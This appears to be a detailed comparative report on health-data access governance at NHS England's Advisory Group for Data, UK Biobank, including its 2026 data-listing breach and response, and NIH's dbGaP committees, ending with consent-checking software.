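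Neither lay member attended, but the meeting was still valid because the quorum requires two staff members and no lay member. The group spent much of the day telling applicants to involve patients and the public more, and it discussed a paper on how NHS England should require this. Nobody present had the job of speaking for patients and the public, though the specialists may well have made the same points as the lay members would have. The quorum rule still protects the data holder's representation better than the public's.

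One further item was confidential, and NHS England published neither its subject nor the advice. The list of attendees shows that the head of legal, another legal manager and someone from the data access team observed the discussion. The guidance allows NHS England to seek advice in private before making decisions, but the confidentiality also prevents the public from knowing whether the item concerned an outside company or NHS England itself.

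### Internal uses of data

The agenda for 4 June 2026 had a heading for internal requests, with nothing under it. One meeting does not show how often NHS England brings its own uses to the group, but the minutes of other meetings give some idea of the group's role.

Much of AGD's work concerns new data collections. In June 2025 members supported a plan to collect and link data from national screening programmes, and asked NHS England to tell the public which uses were for patients' own care and which were for research. In March 2024 they backed a new collection about people receiving long-term care, but found that the supporting papers were inconsistent about when AGD would review later requests for the data. The chair also warned that the list of possible applicants could mislead people because it left out companies.

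AGD has not always heard early about new uses of patient data. In December 2024, members suggested that NHS England tell them about a new use before it told the public (NHS England, 2024). Other bodies also make some internal decisions. NHS England's *Terms of reference for the Federated Data Platform Programme Data Governance Group* gives that group the power to approve privacy assessments for the platform, a shared system for NHS data. In June 2026, the Caldicott Guardian's representative, a member of NHS England's staff, gave AGD's members a brief update on the Data Governance Group's work.

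### Precedents and SIRO approvals

The Department wants NHS England to keep using precedents, and expects fewer requests to reach AGD as staff and members agree more precedents. The group therefore advises both on individual requests that are complex, new or contentious and on the precedents themselves, which NHS England now also calls "reusable decisions".

The group does not accept every proposed precedent. In June 2025 it reviewed a plan to extend England's electronic prescription service to the Isle of Man. NHS England asked whether the review could serve as a precedent for other jurisdictions. The group said no, because each jurisdiction had its own legal arrangements, but agreed that later reviews could be shorter.

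The independent members review a sample of files to check how staff apply precedents. These reviews began in March 2024 and were monthly by 2026. The group's secretariat picks the files. Members read them before the meeting, with about 15 minutes of preparation for each, and fill in a template. NHS England publishes only the main points.

On 4 June 2026 the group reviewed six files and concluded that staff had used the right precedent in all of them. IGARD had found errors in 27% of its much larger sample, but six files are too few to show an improvement. If staff still made errors at the old rate, a random sample of six would contain none about 15% of the time (0.73^6). The detailed notes also record problems in two files, despite the group's conclusion. In one, two documents cited different precedents. In the other, the University of Hull appeared to have brought in a new organisation to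 process the data without telling NHS England, and reviewers could not tell which precedent would cover that.

Oversight after approval looked worse. Recipients are supposed to file a compliance report each year, but reviewers could not find an up-to-date one in any of the six files. Four seemed to have none, and in the other two the latest dated from early 2024. Part of the cause was NHS England's document system, which did not always display files that staff had uploaded, so some of the reports may exist. But staff cannot act on reports they cannot find, and the SIRO's representative acknowledged that the fault affected all applications, not just the sample. Members asked NHS England to consider closing the precedent route to recipients without a report. At present, a recipient can apparently miss its reports and still get an extension without review by any committee. One of the six applications,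 from the University of Essex, had never been before AGD or either of its predecessors.

The group also heard on 4 June of three approvals that the SIRO had signed between five and thirteen weeks earlier. Two were for the Office for National Statistics, covering medicines and mental health data, and the third gave a University College London cancer study more data. Members supported all three, but asked what had happened to their earlier advice that the Office should consult the public further about the medicines data.

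### Whether NHS England follows the advice

No confirmed case of NHS England overriding AGD has come to light, but this is weak evidence that it never happens, because the published records make such cases hard to spot. AGD's minutes, like IGARD's, record the group's advice but not the decision that followed. A reader would have to match the minutes to entries in the public register, which doesn't list refused applications, and then work out whether each applicant had made the changes AGD wanted.

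NHS England publishes even less about requests that staff withdraw during a meeting, and usually leaves out what members said about them. It made an exception in June 2025 for Sanius Health, a company that wanted data for a project on sickle cell disease. Staff withdrew the application, but the SIRO's representative asked for the advice to be published anyway. Members could not work out what the research project was, or what commercial interest the company and its drug-company partner had in the results.

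NHS England presents the group as a strong safeguard. In *Independent Chair*, its advertisement for Irvine's successor, it wrote that the discussions and published minutes make the advice "transparent, thorough and rigorous". This claim covers the advice but not the decisions. Apart from confidential items, the minutes largely support it. They show what worried the group about Clarivate or Johnson & Johnson in more detail than most data holders offer.

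### A new chair and the planned transfer

Jon Fistein, who has a background in medicine, law and information governance and once served on IGARD, became chair in early 2026. A surgeon, a GP and an academic researcher joined with him as independent members through open recruitment. In *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data*, a post on NHS England's website, Fistein describes the group as "an external check that keeps the system honest with itself". He also writes that independent members hold no employment with NHS England, so either the zero-hours contracts have ended or he does not count them as employment.

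The group may soon advise a different data holder. The government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. At the end of June 2026, responsibility for data had not yet been transferred. Fistein expected the transfer in the coming year and said that AGD would continue its work throughout.

At present the Secretary of State can direct NHS England to collect data, and also issues the guidance on how NHS England must protect it. If the Department takes over the data, ministers will be writing guidance for their own officials, unless Parliament puts the safeguards into law or has someone else write the guidance.

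## UK Biobank: staff review with a board committee for hard cases

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions, had measurements taken, gave blood, urine and saliva, and agreed to let the charity follow their health through their medical records. Researchers have been able to apply for the data since March 2012.

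All UK Biobank participants gave broad consent for researchers from any country, academic or commercial, to use their data for health-related research in the public interest, whereas most patients whose records NHS England holds never agreed to any research. UK Biobank therefore has less to decide about each request, and the charity's staff make most of those decisions.

### How staff review a request

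UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) require every researcher to register first. A staff group called the Access Team checks that the person works for the institution they name and is a "bona fide", or genuine, researcher. It looks at a CV, a list of peer-reviewed publications and the department's website, and aims to finish within five days. By 2026 it was also checking institutions and individuals with sanctions software.

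The lead researcher then sends in an application with a lay summary, the scientific rationale and the names of everyone on the project. The Access Team checks that the application is complete. A separate Scientific Team judges whether the work is health-related and in the public interest.

UK Biobank deliberately keeps its requirements for proposals low. It accepts broad aims and does not ask for a hypothesis, although it would turn down a proposal to study "anything about everything". Staff do not question the science unless it looks untenable, absurd or unethical. Most projects need no separate ethics approval, because UK Biobank's general approval from a research ethics committee covers them.

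The Scientific Team can do one of four things with an application for data:

- approve it and list it for the board's Access Committee "for information only";
- return it to the applicant for changes;
- send it to the committee with a recommendation to decline;
- send it to the committee because it is unusual or contentious, or raises a new ethical or legal question.

Staff can therefore approve a request on their own but cannot refuse one. This protects applicants from an over-cautious employee. There is less protection against an employee who approves too readily, because it depends on a committee member picking the application out of a list. Members may query any application at any time, but they meet only once a quarter, and staff usually approve a request within weeks.

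The committee itself considers every request for biological samples, which run out, and every request to contact participants again.

Once UK Biobank has approved a project, the researchers' institution pays a fee and signs the charity's data sharing agreement, called a Material Transfer Agreement, which usually runs for three years. Researchers must publish their findings, return their results and file a yearly report. Staff compare the publications with the approved project and check the authors against the list of registered researchers. The charity has described the yearly declarations as a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, which is an overstatement because the institutions write them and submit them only once a year.

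### When staff took over routine approvals

Under UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011), the study's principal investigator made a recommendation on every application, and the committee had to confirm it. By July 2022, staff were approving routine applications themselves. UK Biobank presented the 2022 rules as a simpler version of an unchanged policy, and did not say when or why it stopped requiring the committee's confirmation.

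The most likely reason is the number of applications. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, the committee agreed to accept exploratory projects, and applications from abroad rose sharply, especially from the United States. Between 2012 and mid-2024, researchers downloaded data for more than 4,000 projects, or over 80 approvals for each quarterly meeting. IGARD needed to meet almost weekly to handle a smaller load. UK Biobank's committee could not have discussed each project in any depth without meeting far more often.

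### Two committees of the board

The board appoints the Access Committee, which sets access policy and decides difficult cases. Under its terms of reference, last updated in May 2025, the committee has at least two of the charity's directors and up to four external members (UK Biobank, 2025). They serve for up to three years at a time, with no stated limit on renewals. Two members make a quorum, and both can be directors.

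The committee reserves no seat for a lay member or a participant. The 2011 rules required a "non-scientist" chair with a background in law or ethics, but the 2025 terms do not. The current chair, Sir Michael Ferguson, is a professor of life sciences at the University of Dundee and a governor of the Wellcome Trust, one of UK Biobank's main funders. According to UK Biobank's web page on the committee, the other members come from universities and research institutes. Michael Parker of Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford, gives ethical advice on particular applications.

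Unlike IGARD and the Advisory Group for Data, this committee decides cases itself. If its members are not unanimous, the case goes to the full board. But the directors on the committee are responsible for the charity that holds the data, so even those who are not employees are a weaker outside check than IGARD's members were. The design is close to what Cheah and Piasecki recommend, which is an institution's own committee with some outside members.

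The Ethics Advisory Committee advises the board and the Access Committee. According to UK Biobank (2025), it has up to three directors, four external members and two participants, all appointed by the board and independent of day-to-day management. Its quorum is three, including at least one director but not necessarily a participant. It leaves individual applications to the Access Committee unless that committee asks for help or its own members see a clear and important issue. So its participant members do not normally review requests for data. The Access Committee can also refer an application to a separate Participant Advisory Group for comment.

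The Ethics Advisory Committee, a sub-committee of UK Biobank's board, replaced an independent Ethics and Governance Council that could see the status of every application under the 2011 rules. The 2022 procedures gave the committee a representative at the Access Committee's meetings, which keeps some of the council's connection to access decisions. Within about ten years, UK Biobank had also moved routine approval from its board to its staff.

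### Appeals, and what the public can see

An applicant who learns that UK Biobank intends to refuse access has three months to ask for reconsideration. The Access Committee or the board then aims to reconsider the case within another three months, with expert advice if necessary. Nobody outside the charity hears the appeal. If the refusal stands, the applicant cannot submit the same proposal for a year unless the committee has invited a revised version. Participants cannot use this process to challenge an approved project, though they can leave the study at any time.

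UK Biobank publishes a summary of every approved project on its website, with details of the researchers and the resulting papers. Participants can look up what any approved team set out to study, even if the request was routine. These summaries are more complete than the NHS minutes in one respect, because the minutes cover only requests that reach the advisory group.

The published record does not include the reasons for access decisions. The Access Committee's approved minutes go to the board, and its terms of reference do not provide for publishing them, whereas NHS England publishes its advisory group's minutes. The list of approved projects leaves out refusals, so outsiders cannot work out how often UK Biobank refuses requests. The project summaries also do not give the committee's view of contentious requests.

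In 2011 UK Biobank committed to highlighting contentious uses on its website, including proposed ones, so that participants and the public could comment before a decision. The communication section of its 2022 procedures does not include this commitment.

### Insurers and race science

Two disputes tested how far "health-related research in the public interest" stretches, and whether UK Biobank could enforce it.

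The first, in 2023, was about insurance companies' use of the data. The access policy does not exclude insurers. The charity applies the same test to companies and universities, and its officers ask what the research is for, not who will profit, which is consistent with a consent form that allowed commercial use. But a volunteer who hoped to help prevent disease might not think that helping insurers predict it benefits the same people. Reasonable people could decide such a case either way, so the decision needed a published explanation. After press coverage of the issue, 31 participants withdrew.

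In 2024 researchers who promote "race science", the claim that races differ in inherited abilities, said that they had UK Biobank data. A committee can refuse an application that openly proposes such work, but it cannot stop an approved researcher from passing on a copy or changing the subject after approval. UK Biobank also could not easily check such claims, because it had been sending copies of its data to researchers around the world for 12 years. In 2026 a committee of its board acknowledged that some researchers had used data for purposes other than health research, but it gave no number or examples.

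UK Biobank's general defence is that the data carry no names, addresses or NHS numbers, and that it knows of nobody who has identified a participant without that person's help. This addresses concerns about privacy, but not the objections of people who don't want insurers or race scientists to use their data at all.

Privacy campaigners at medConfidential pressed the charity on several issues in these years. Their *consolidated biobank questions* (2026) reports that they had published five sets of questions by March 2026 and that some were still unanswered.

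### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer-to-consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download free, but three appeared to offer the records of individual participants.

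Staff compared the three sellers' samples and screenshots with the charity's files and traced them to approved research projects. UK Biobank (2026) published the fullest account in June, in a report by an Oversight Committee that the board had set up.

| Approved project | What the seller offered | What the hospital told UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records of all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login and exported the data |
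| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant records | The data set it obtained from the seller was not the one it had received for its project |
| Tongji Hospital | Data not described in the listing; a sample held some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account and exported the data |

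The Beijing case remains the most confusing. The data set the hospital obtained from the seller came from another approved project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the identifiers in the seller's screenshot matched the Beijing project, and nobody has explained how they ended up in it.

UK Biobank banned four hospitals: Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji. Early reports, such as Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), mentioned three institutions. UK Biobank has said it may revisit the bans on Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when it finishes investigating.

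Much of this account depends on what the hospitals said. The Oversight Committee stressed that UK Biobank could not independently verify their statements, and that nobody knew the sellers' motives or who stood to gain. The figure of 500,000 comes from the seller's description in the listing, for which UK Biobank saw only screenshots showing part of the data.

In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said on 23 April that the owner of the marketplace, Xianyu, did not believe anyone had bought data from the three listings. The owner may have missed sales, because Xianyu cannot deliver data and sellers send files by other means, such as an online storage service. A deal agreed in private messages need not appear in Xianyu's records. UK Biobank's own contractor got a participant data set from one seller, and the lead researcher in Beijing got one from another.

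### Nine days before participants heard

UK Biobank told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on 17 April, and the government on 20 April. Alibaba then removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. The full board did not hear until 21 April, a week after the email.

Participants heard of the sale on 23 April, when the minister Ian Murray made his statement and UK Biobank posted a notice on its website. The charity then began to contact the roughly 425,000 people on its list, by email from 28 April and by letter from 1 May. It staggered the emails, partly to keep spam filters from blocking them. Many people learned of the sale from the news. The Oversight Committee found that the delay in contacting participants was the main cause of their dissatisfaction.

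Few participants withdrew after the news that the data were on sale. By 22 May UK Biobank had received 276 requests to withdraw and confirmed 158 of them, or about one withdrawal for every 2,700 people it could contact. That was slightly fewer than the 166 withdrawals that followed earlier press coverage of researchers in China using the data, but 109 of the new requests were still undecided.

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone on the morning of the statement, cutting off analyses that were still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say it expected the platform to be back in early May. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded projects.

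### How the records left the platform

From 2012, researchers downloaded the data that UK Biobank had approved for them and promised to delete their copies at the end of the project. In 2021 the charity opened the Research Analysis Platform, where they could analyse data without downloading it. At first only the largest files, such as whole genome sequences, had to stay there. Researchers could still download the rest until August 2024, when UK Biobank put a technical block on downloads of nearly all the original data files.

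The block did not cover files that researchers had made themselves, because they need to download their results to publish them. No person or program checked whether a file of results was really a table of participants. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings altered the data so that the platform treated the files as results, and then exported them.

The charity had known of this trick for years. Its 2022 procedures forbade researchers from making a trivial change to a genetic sequence, "such as adding a '0'", so that it would count as their own work. UK Biobank relied on that rule, and later on compulsory training, although it could have had someone check the files.

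The missing safeguard is an output check, sometimes called an airlock, which holds every file on the platform until a person or program confirms that it contains no individual records. In March 2026, a month before the listings, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) pointed out that the platform seemed to lack this check and that nobody independent had assessed the platform.

UK Biobank had begun work on a check in March 2025 and had gone out to tender in February 2026. It wanted an automated system because it calculated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. The part of the system that makes the decisions was due between April and June 2027. The staffing estimate is a reasonable ground for caution about cost. But in 2025 the charity had also agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it had such a check, and participants'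 hospital diagnoses were already on the platform without one.

In the charity's defence, secure platforms on this scale did not exist when it opened in 2012, and downloads were then the normal way to share data. Its contractor also watched for unusual downloads, but the alerts came only after the data had been downloaded.

### Copies in other places

Besides the gap in the platform, there was the problem of researchers putting participants' data online by accident. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* noted that in March 2026 UK Biobank had confirmed dozens of such cases. Journals often ask authors to publish their analysis code, and researchers who upload it to a public site such as GitHub sometimes upload the data files with it. Other people may copy the files before anyone notices.

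Older downloads make such accidents possible. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the rules changed in 2024. Around 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies, although their agreements had ended. Another 200 or so had exemptions that let them keep data, typically until the end of 2026.

The board accepted all nine of the Oversight Committee's recommendations. They include an output check before the platform reopens, a full review of how the charity approves researchers, a dedicated security team, and audits of whether institutions have deleted old copies. Under the recommendations, a new standing committee of the board would hear of incidents within 24 hours and take them to the full board where necessary. Outside researchers would study how easily someone could identify participants, taking account of the latest AI models.

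All five members of the review sat on UK Biobank committees. Three were the chairs of the audit committee, the Access Committee and the Ethics Advisory Committee, and two were external members of the Information Governance Committee. An outside risk expert advised them. The charity's general counsel, who had helped to run the response, was the review's secretary and one of the executives interviewed. The members also spoke to two participants, both chosen by the charity's head of participant engagement.

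The report is franker than that list suggests. The committee apologised for slow policing of researchers and published figures that embarrass the charity. But the chair of the Access Committee helped judge a system that his own committee oversees. The report also does not examine why the board allowed unchecked downloads for so long, a question an outside reviewer would probably have pressed harder.

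### The regulator's enquiries

The ICO opened two enquiries. One concerned UK Biobank's own notification, and the charity answered the ICO's questions by the 5 May deadline. In the other, the ICO's criminal investigators were looking at whether someone outside the charity had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them. The ICO had not published an outcome for either enquiry when the Oversight Committee reported. UK Biobank also notified the Charity Commission, its research ethics committee and the Human Tissue Authority.

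The government promised new guidance on control of data from research studies, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026) records. Health officials were also preparing requirements for secure data environments, and the platform will have to meet any that apply to it.

### A slow reopening

The early May date and the next one both passed. Sir Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive and principal investigator, then promised phased access from September in a notice to researchers in *UKB-RAP*. Researchers posting under the notice on 10 September said they had still heard nothing.

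On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found the platform secure. On 13 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the bodies that control NHS data to approve researchers' return, which would happen in stages. UK Biobank also planned to check the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and their institutions more strictly, and to actively look for breaches and punish them.

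The relaunched platform will have manual output checks, compulsory two-factor login and a 15-minute inactivity limit, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. UK Biobank had hoped to avoid the cost of manual checks, but will now use them at least until the automated system is ready. It still bars some researchers who have not removed participants' data from private code repositories.

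### What a committee could have prevented

If the hospitals' accounts are right, a better committee almost certainly could not have stopped the sale at Second Xiangya or Tongji by refusing the applications. The projects had met UK Biobank's criteria, and the postgraduate and the temporary employee were not on the applications. Lay members and published minutes are useful, but they would not have brought those two people to a reviewer's attention.

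Reviewers could have asked more about the institutions. UK Biobank checked that a hospital had a record of health research and faced no sanctions, but relied largely on contract terms to make the hospital control logins and stored data. The stricter vetting planned for the reopening should help, and may turn away institutions that cannot explain who uses their accounts. It will do less to prevent misuse by a dishonest employee at a well-run hospital.

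Refusing all applicants from China would have been a drastic policy decision. Participants had consented to use by researchers around the world on equal terms, and in 2019 UK Biobank's backers attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to apply. A ban would have prevented these three listings, but it would also have shut out honest researchers and left the gap in the platform open to dishonest users elsewhere.

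The Access Committee could have prevented the exports through its role in setting policy. It or the board could have refused to let any results leave the platform until someone was checking them. Researchers would have waited longer, or the charity would have had to fund dozens of checkers. The choice of whether to require checks mattered far more than the approval of any single project, and only the board received the minutes that might explain it.

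The great advantage of an output check over vetting is that it works no matter who is using the system. But a checker can miss records that someone has disguised, and an outsider with a borrowed login could still read data on the screen. The Oversight Committee is therefore too confident in expecting that once the check is running, an incident like this one "should no longer be possible". The committee also raised a newer problem. Researchers may train an AI model on participants' records, and someone who later has the model's weights may be able to make it reproduce some of those records. Output checkers will need a rule for weights, because a file of weights looks nothing like a table of patients.

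Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight should continue after approval. He would keep access review, but tie technical controls such as audit logs to institutions accountable for what happens to the data later. The Second Xiangya project supports his argument, because it had run for several years and already held an older download when the listing appeared. Even a perfect output check would have left a copy of participants' data at the hospital.

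Those older copies are now the hardest part of the problem. UK Biobank can audit researchers under its agreement and plans to start with the riskiest cases. An auditor can search a hospital's servers and storage devices, but cannot prove that nobody kept another copy at home.

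## dbGaP: committees of US government employees

Approved researchers can download data from dbGaP, the US genomic archive, to their own institutions' computers, as UK Biobank's researchers could until 2024. Committees made up entirely of US government employees decide each request themselves, whereas at NHS England an executive decides after hearing the committee's advice. According to an undated NIH overview, dbGaP's studies had more than a million participants, and applicants came from 41 countries.

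### Who sits on the committees

NIH consists of separate institutes and centres for cancer, ageing, mental health and other fields. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* explains that a request usually goes to the committee of the institute that registered the study. Some institutes share a committee. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* mentions one shared by four institutes that work on addiction, ageing and mental health. A few large projects, such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, have had their own committees.

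NIH's *Charge and Roster Data Access Committees (DACs)* (2008) names the chairs of 12 committees, three of them at the genome institute, NHGRI. It calls for members to be senior federal employees with expertise in science, bioethics or research on human subjects. A committee may consult outsiders, but they cannot vote. NIH (2026) still describes the members as federal employees.

NIH also set up a central committee for data that participants had released for general research. NIH's *Charge to the Central Data Access Committee* calls for members from at least seven institutes or centres and sets the quorum at four members. The attached roster lists seven people from only six institutes. All held senior posts in NIH's research programmes.

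None of those seven was independent of the data holder, and neither charge reserves a seat for a patient, research participant or other lay member. NHS England's quorum rule allows meetings without lay members, whereas NIH's rules leave them off the committees altogether.

Members of a staff committee know the data, and they have less reason than the researchers who produced it to keep rivals from using it, a danger that Shabani and colleagues described. But an institute that paid for a data set wants people to use it, and some applicants may hold its grants. The committees also rule on requests from NIH employees who want the data to oversee research programmes. NHS England, by contrast, asks outsiders to advise on some of its own uses of data.

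Participants can find out about approved projects but have no part in approving them. For each one, the dbGaP website gives the lead researcher's name and institution, the research statement and a non-technical summary. NIH (2017) collected public comments on dbGaP, including one from a participant in an NIH genetic study who asked for information on results and for updates to participants on how projects were going.

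### From request to close-out

NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* says that only a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher may apply. Students and postdoctoral researchers can work on the data under that person's supervision. The committee may never learn their names, because the list of collaborators is not generally meant to include supervised students and technical staff, according to the *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009) from NCBI, the NIH centre that manages the database. Unlike the postgraduate blamed for the Second Xiangya export at UK Biobank, a supervised student on a dbGaP project would have had the right to use the data, with only the supervisor to vouch for them.

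Applicants choose data by consent group, which is everyone in a study who agreed to the same uses. The groups within a study do not overlap, so a researcher who wants data on every participant in a study with three groups has to satisfy three sets of limits. One project can include requests to several studies, and each request goes to the committee responsible for that study.

The research use statement sets out the aims, the study design, the analysis plan and how the work fits the data use limitations. In 2017 its limit was 2,000 characters. The applicant must also name an IT director, a senior official with the authority to enforce NIH's security rules at the institution.

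The institution's signing official, who can legally bind the institution and usually works in its research office, reviews the request before the committee does. By signing, the official affirms that the institution has followed the law and its own policies, and that its other departments, such as IT, agree to NIH's principles. The official can also send the request back to the researcher. An employee of the applicant's own institution therefore does much of the vetting. That employee may be careful, but the institution wants the research to go ahead.

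The committee then approves the request, rejects it or asks for a revision. Approval lasts one year, and the researcher must renew or close the project before the year ends. A researcher who changes institutions has to close the project and apply again from the new institution.

When a project closes, the researcher and the institution must destroy all copies of the data, and the signing official must verify this. The data use agreement that NIH updated in January 2025 allows one exception. The institution may keep encrypted copies of the minimum data it needs to support its results or to comply with the law, its own retention policy or a journal's rules. It may not use those copies to answer new questions.

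NIH estimates that a renewal or close-out takes the researcher 15 minutes and the official 18 minutes. A form that short is unlikely to reveal much about how a laboratory handled the data, but it gives NIH a chance each year to end access. A researcher who misses the deadline may lose access to every data set NIH has approved for them. NHS England is apparently more lenient about missed reports.

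### Does the study fit the consent?

NIH labels each consent group with a standard term. "General research use" is the broadest label. "Disease-specific" limits the data to research on a named disease, and a further label may rule out commercial use.

Suppose volunteers in a breast cancer study agreed only to research on cancer, and the university that submitted their data labelled the data "disease-specific (cancer)". A team's request to look for inherited variants that raise the risk of ovarian cancer fits the label, which covers any cancer. The committee should reject a second team's request to look for variants that raise the risk of heart disease, however useful the results might be, because heart disease is outside the label. That team could drop these data from its project and apply for others with a broader label.

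A third team wants to know why a common chemotherapy drug damages some patients' hearts. The patients have cancer, but the illness under study is heart disease, so committees might disagree about whether this is cancer research. A committee would most likely ask the team to explain the connection to cancer.

The applicant's employer can matter as well. If the volunteers had also ruled out commercial use, a drug company's request would fail even if its plan were the same as the ovarian cancer team's.

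### A narrow test with wide powers behind it

The committee would not normally judge the merit of the ovarian cancer study. NIH's 2007 policy mentioned scientific appropriateness, but under the 2008 charge, committees check requests against NIH policy, any programme-specific requirements and the data use limitations. A study can pass these checks even if it is badly designed, would repeat another team's work or would bring the public little benefit. IGARD and its successor, by contrast, regularly questioned applicants about benefits.

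In NIH's defence, the participants agreed to certain kinds of research, and the committee checks that the proposed research is one of them. Data do not run out, so a poor study does not prevent a better one. If officials judged merit, they would also be choosing between competing teams' ideas, and might favour researchers their institute already funds.

The committees look further when a study could hurt the people it describes, and may ask for more information if it could stigmatise a group. The agreement in force since 25 January 2025 goes much further, allowing NIH to reject a request or end a project if it has significant potential to harm participants, their families, the groups they belong to or US national security, "or for any reason at NIH's discretion".

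The routine test is therefore narrow, but NIH has given itself almost unlimited power to refuse requests. It lists only approved projects, so the public might never learn of a request that it rejected for political reasons.

### Approvals, rejections and waiting times

NIH's undated overview reports that committees had approved 20,272 of the 30,374 requests submitted since 2007, or about two-thirds. The remaining third can include requests that were still under review, withdrawn or returned for changes, so it is not a refusal rate. By July 2018, approvals had reached 42,292. NIH also counts approvals and disapprovals separately for each committee. A committee's high refusal rate could mean that it was strict, or only that its data carried more restrictions.

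NIH lists three common reasons for rejection:

- The applicant's ethics approval letter does not meet the data set's requirements.
- The research statement does not fit the data use limitations.
- The form has the wrong people on it. For example, the applicant leaves out the IT director or lists a collaborator from another institution.

Only the second concerns how the researcher wants to use the data. A rejected applicant receives a comment explaining why, and can correct the problem and resubmit.

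In 2017, NCBI put the average committee review at two weeks, but researchers report that the whole process takes longer. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* surveyed 80 people who had used dbGaP about how long they had taken to complete their first application and receive the data. Thirty said less than three months and another 30 said three to four months. These answers can be consistent with NCBI's average because they include the time spent filling in forms, getting a signature and, for many, getting ethics approval.

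Speed also depended on the committee. In the 2017 comments, Manish Gala of Massachusetts General Hospital wrote that several committees took one to three business days, while one at the National Cancer Institute was taking two months against a target of 21 business days. He reported the same wait for renewals. Heping Zhang of Yale complained that there were "so many committees" and suggested that a single one handle renewals. Russ Altman of Stanford called dbGaP a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a consultation, but Gala's complaint is more credible because he also praised the speed of other committees.

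There is less evidence on whether the committees would make the same decision about the same study. In *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) warn that decisions can be inconsistent when several committees review a request, but they don't report how often this happens at NIH. A fair test would be to send identical requests to several committees and compare their decisions.

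Some inconsistency arises before a request reaches NIH. In the survey of 80 users, 13 had needed a full ethics review, 30 had an expedited one, 16 had a waiver and 12 worked at institutions that required no approval. Ethics requirements differ between data sets, which may explain part of this variation. The survey found wide variation between institutions but no clear link to the type of institution.

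### Thirty-eight violations

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* is a published table of 38 cases from 2007 to July 2018. It does not name the people or institutions involved.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data submission | 7 | A researcher submitted data from 77 participants who had not consented to broad sharing |
| Research or data access | 24 | A user emailed unencrypted data to other approved users |
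| Data security | 2 | A user found a weakness in their institution's security before anyone exploited it |
| Publication embargo | 5 | A user published a paper before the date that NIH allowed |

In one case, a researcher did work that was outside the approved request and broke the data use limitations, then included the results in a preprint. NIH suspended the researcher's access for six months and confirmed that the data and analyses had been destroyed. It also recommended that a senior official at the institution check the researcher's future requests against the limitations.

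In another case, a committee correctly turned down a request, but a software bug recorded the refusal as an approval and the applicant downloaded the data. NIH confirmed that the applicant had destroyed the data, then fixed the bug and added further checks.

NIH was at least partly responsible for about a third of the 38 cases. Its staff mislabelled files and its software released the wrong data sets. Committees approved two requests by mistake and another that lacked the required IT director. In seven cases, researchers went beyond their approved projects, and NIH suspended each of them for three or six months. No suspension in the table lasts longer than six months, while UK Biobank banned whole hospitals after the listings of April 2026. The offences were different, though, because none of the 38 cases involved selling data.

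NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* divides the 38 cases by the 42,292 approvals to get a rate of 0.1%. This rate understates violations for two reasons. A project that uses data from ten consent groups can count as ten approvals, while misuse of that data by its researchers may count as one violation. NIH also depends heavily on researchers and institutions to report themselves, so it must miss some violations that they don't report. The table mentions audits of dbGaP's own files and software, but no inspection of a laboratory.

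dbGaP also had a problem with downloaded copies. One submitted data set included a participant who had already withdrawn from the study, and 49 approved users had downloaded it by the time the institution noticed. NIH asked all 49 to destroy their copies and reports that it confirmed they had. The table does not include how NIH confirmed this, and NIH probably had to rely on the users' word.

Even so, the table is a useful precedent because it describes what went wrong in each case and what NIH did about it, including when NIH itself made the mistake. UK Biobank has given no such account of the researchers who strayed from health research. The weakness of NIH's table is that it ends in mid-2018, well before the current security rules.

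### Software that checks consent

NIH's test seems narrow enough for a computer to apply. The Data Use Ontology is a standard, machine-readable vocabulary for the uses that participants have agreed to. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, approved it in 2019, according to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*.

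The terms form a hierarchy in which health research is a kind of general research. A program can therefore infer that data open to general research are open to a health study. A study of prehistoric migration is not health research, so it would not match data that participants gave only for health research.

The Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) on this vocabulary. Every data set has terms for its permitted uses, and applicants choose terms for their proposed research. An algorithm compares the two sets of terms and suggests a decision to the committee. In an example from the standards body GA4GH, a request from a company researcher working on cancer would match any data set that allows both commercial use and cancer research.

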